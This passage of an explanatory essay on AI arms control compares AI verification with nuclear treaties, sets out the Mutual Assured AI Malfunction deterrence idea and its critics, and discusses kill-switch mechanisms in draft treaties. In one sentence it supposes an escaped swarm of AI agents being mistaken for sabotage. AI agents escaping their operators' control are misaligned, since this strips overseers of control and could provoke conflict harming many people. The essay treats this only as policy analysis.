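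- A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can be heard by distant instruments. A training run produces only heat and electrical signals, which may be easy to mistake for something else.
- An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but someone who copies a model's weights has the model.
- A warhead doesn't become easier to build each year at anything like the rate that AI training becomes cheaper. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiations, and AI companies may release dozens of models in that time.

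The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea left it. The same success rate would be inadequate for AI if one secret superintelligence could cause a global disaster, as MIRI fears. It might be good enough if an agreement aimed only to give safety researchers a few more years, or if the two countries were in an assurance game, where neither needs proof that the other is holding back.

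### Sabotage as a substitute for a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of attack could restrain both countries without an agreement. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

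If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might start with spying and secret cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies or, in an extreme case, bomb the data centre. A government that expected this would have less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that this deterrent already exists, and that governments should make it more stable by explaining how they would respond and building data centres far from cities.

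This has an advantage over a treaty, because neither president would have to sign anything or admit foreign inspectors. But each government would still need to know what the other was building. They would have to rely on the same methods that might miss a hidden cluster under a treaty, without inspectors who might find it.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford question whether countries could see enough of each other's progress or be confident that sabotage would stop it. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves through many small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A sabotaged developer may also have copies of its model elsewhere and resume work within weeks. If sabotage only delays a project, the victim has a strong reason to hide its next data centre better.

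An attack could also start a war, so Katzke and Futerman treat the prospect of sabotage as a reason not to race. Accidents add to the danger, because Beijing might mistake an escaped swarm of American AI agents for the start of a sabotage campaign.

Treaty designers still use the threat of sabotage to support their agreements. Plan A includes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", which would put each country's newest computers within the other's reach. Scher and colleagues mention devices that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, though their draft doesn't require them. Such arrangements would make punishment faster and more certain than a bombing raid, but they would also give each government, and any hacker who gained control of the devices, the power to disable much of the other country's AI industry.
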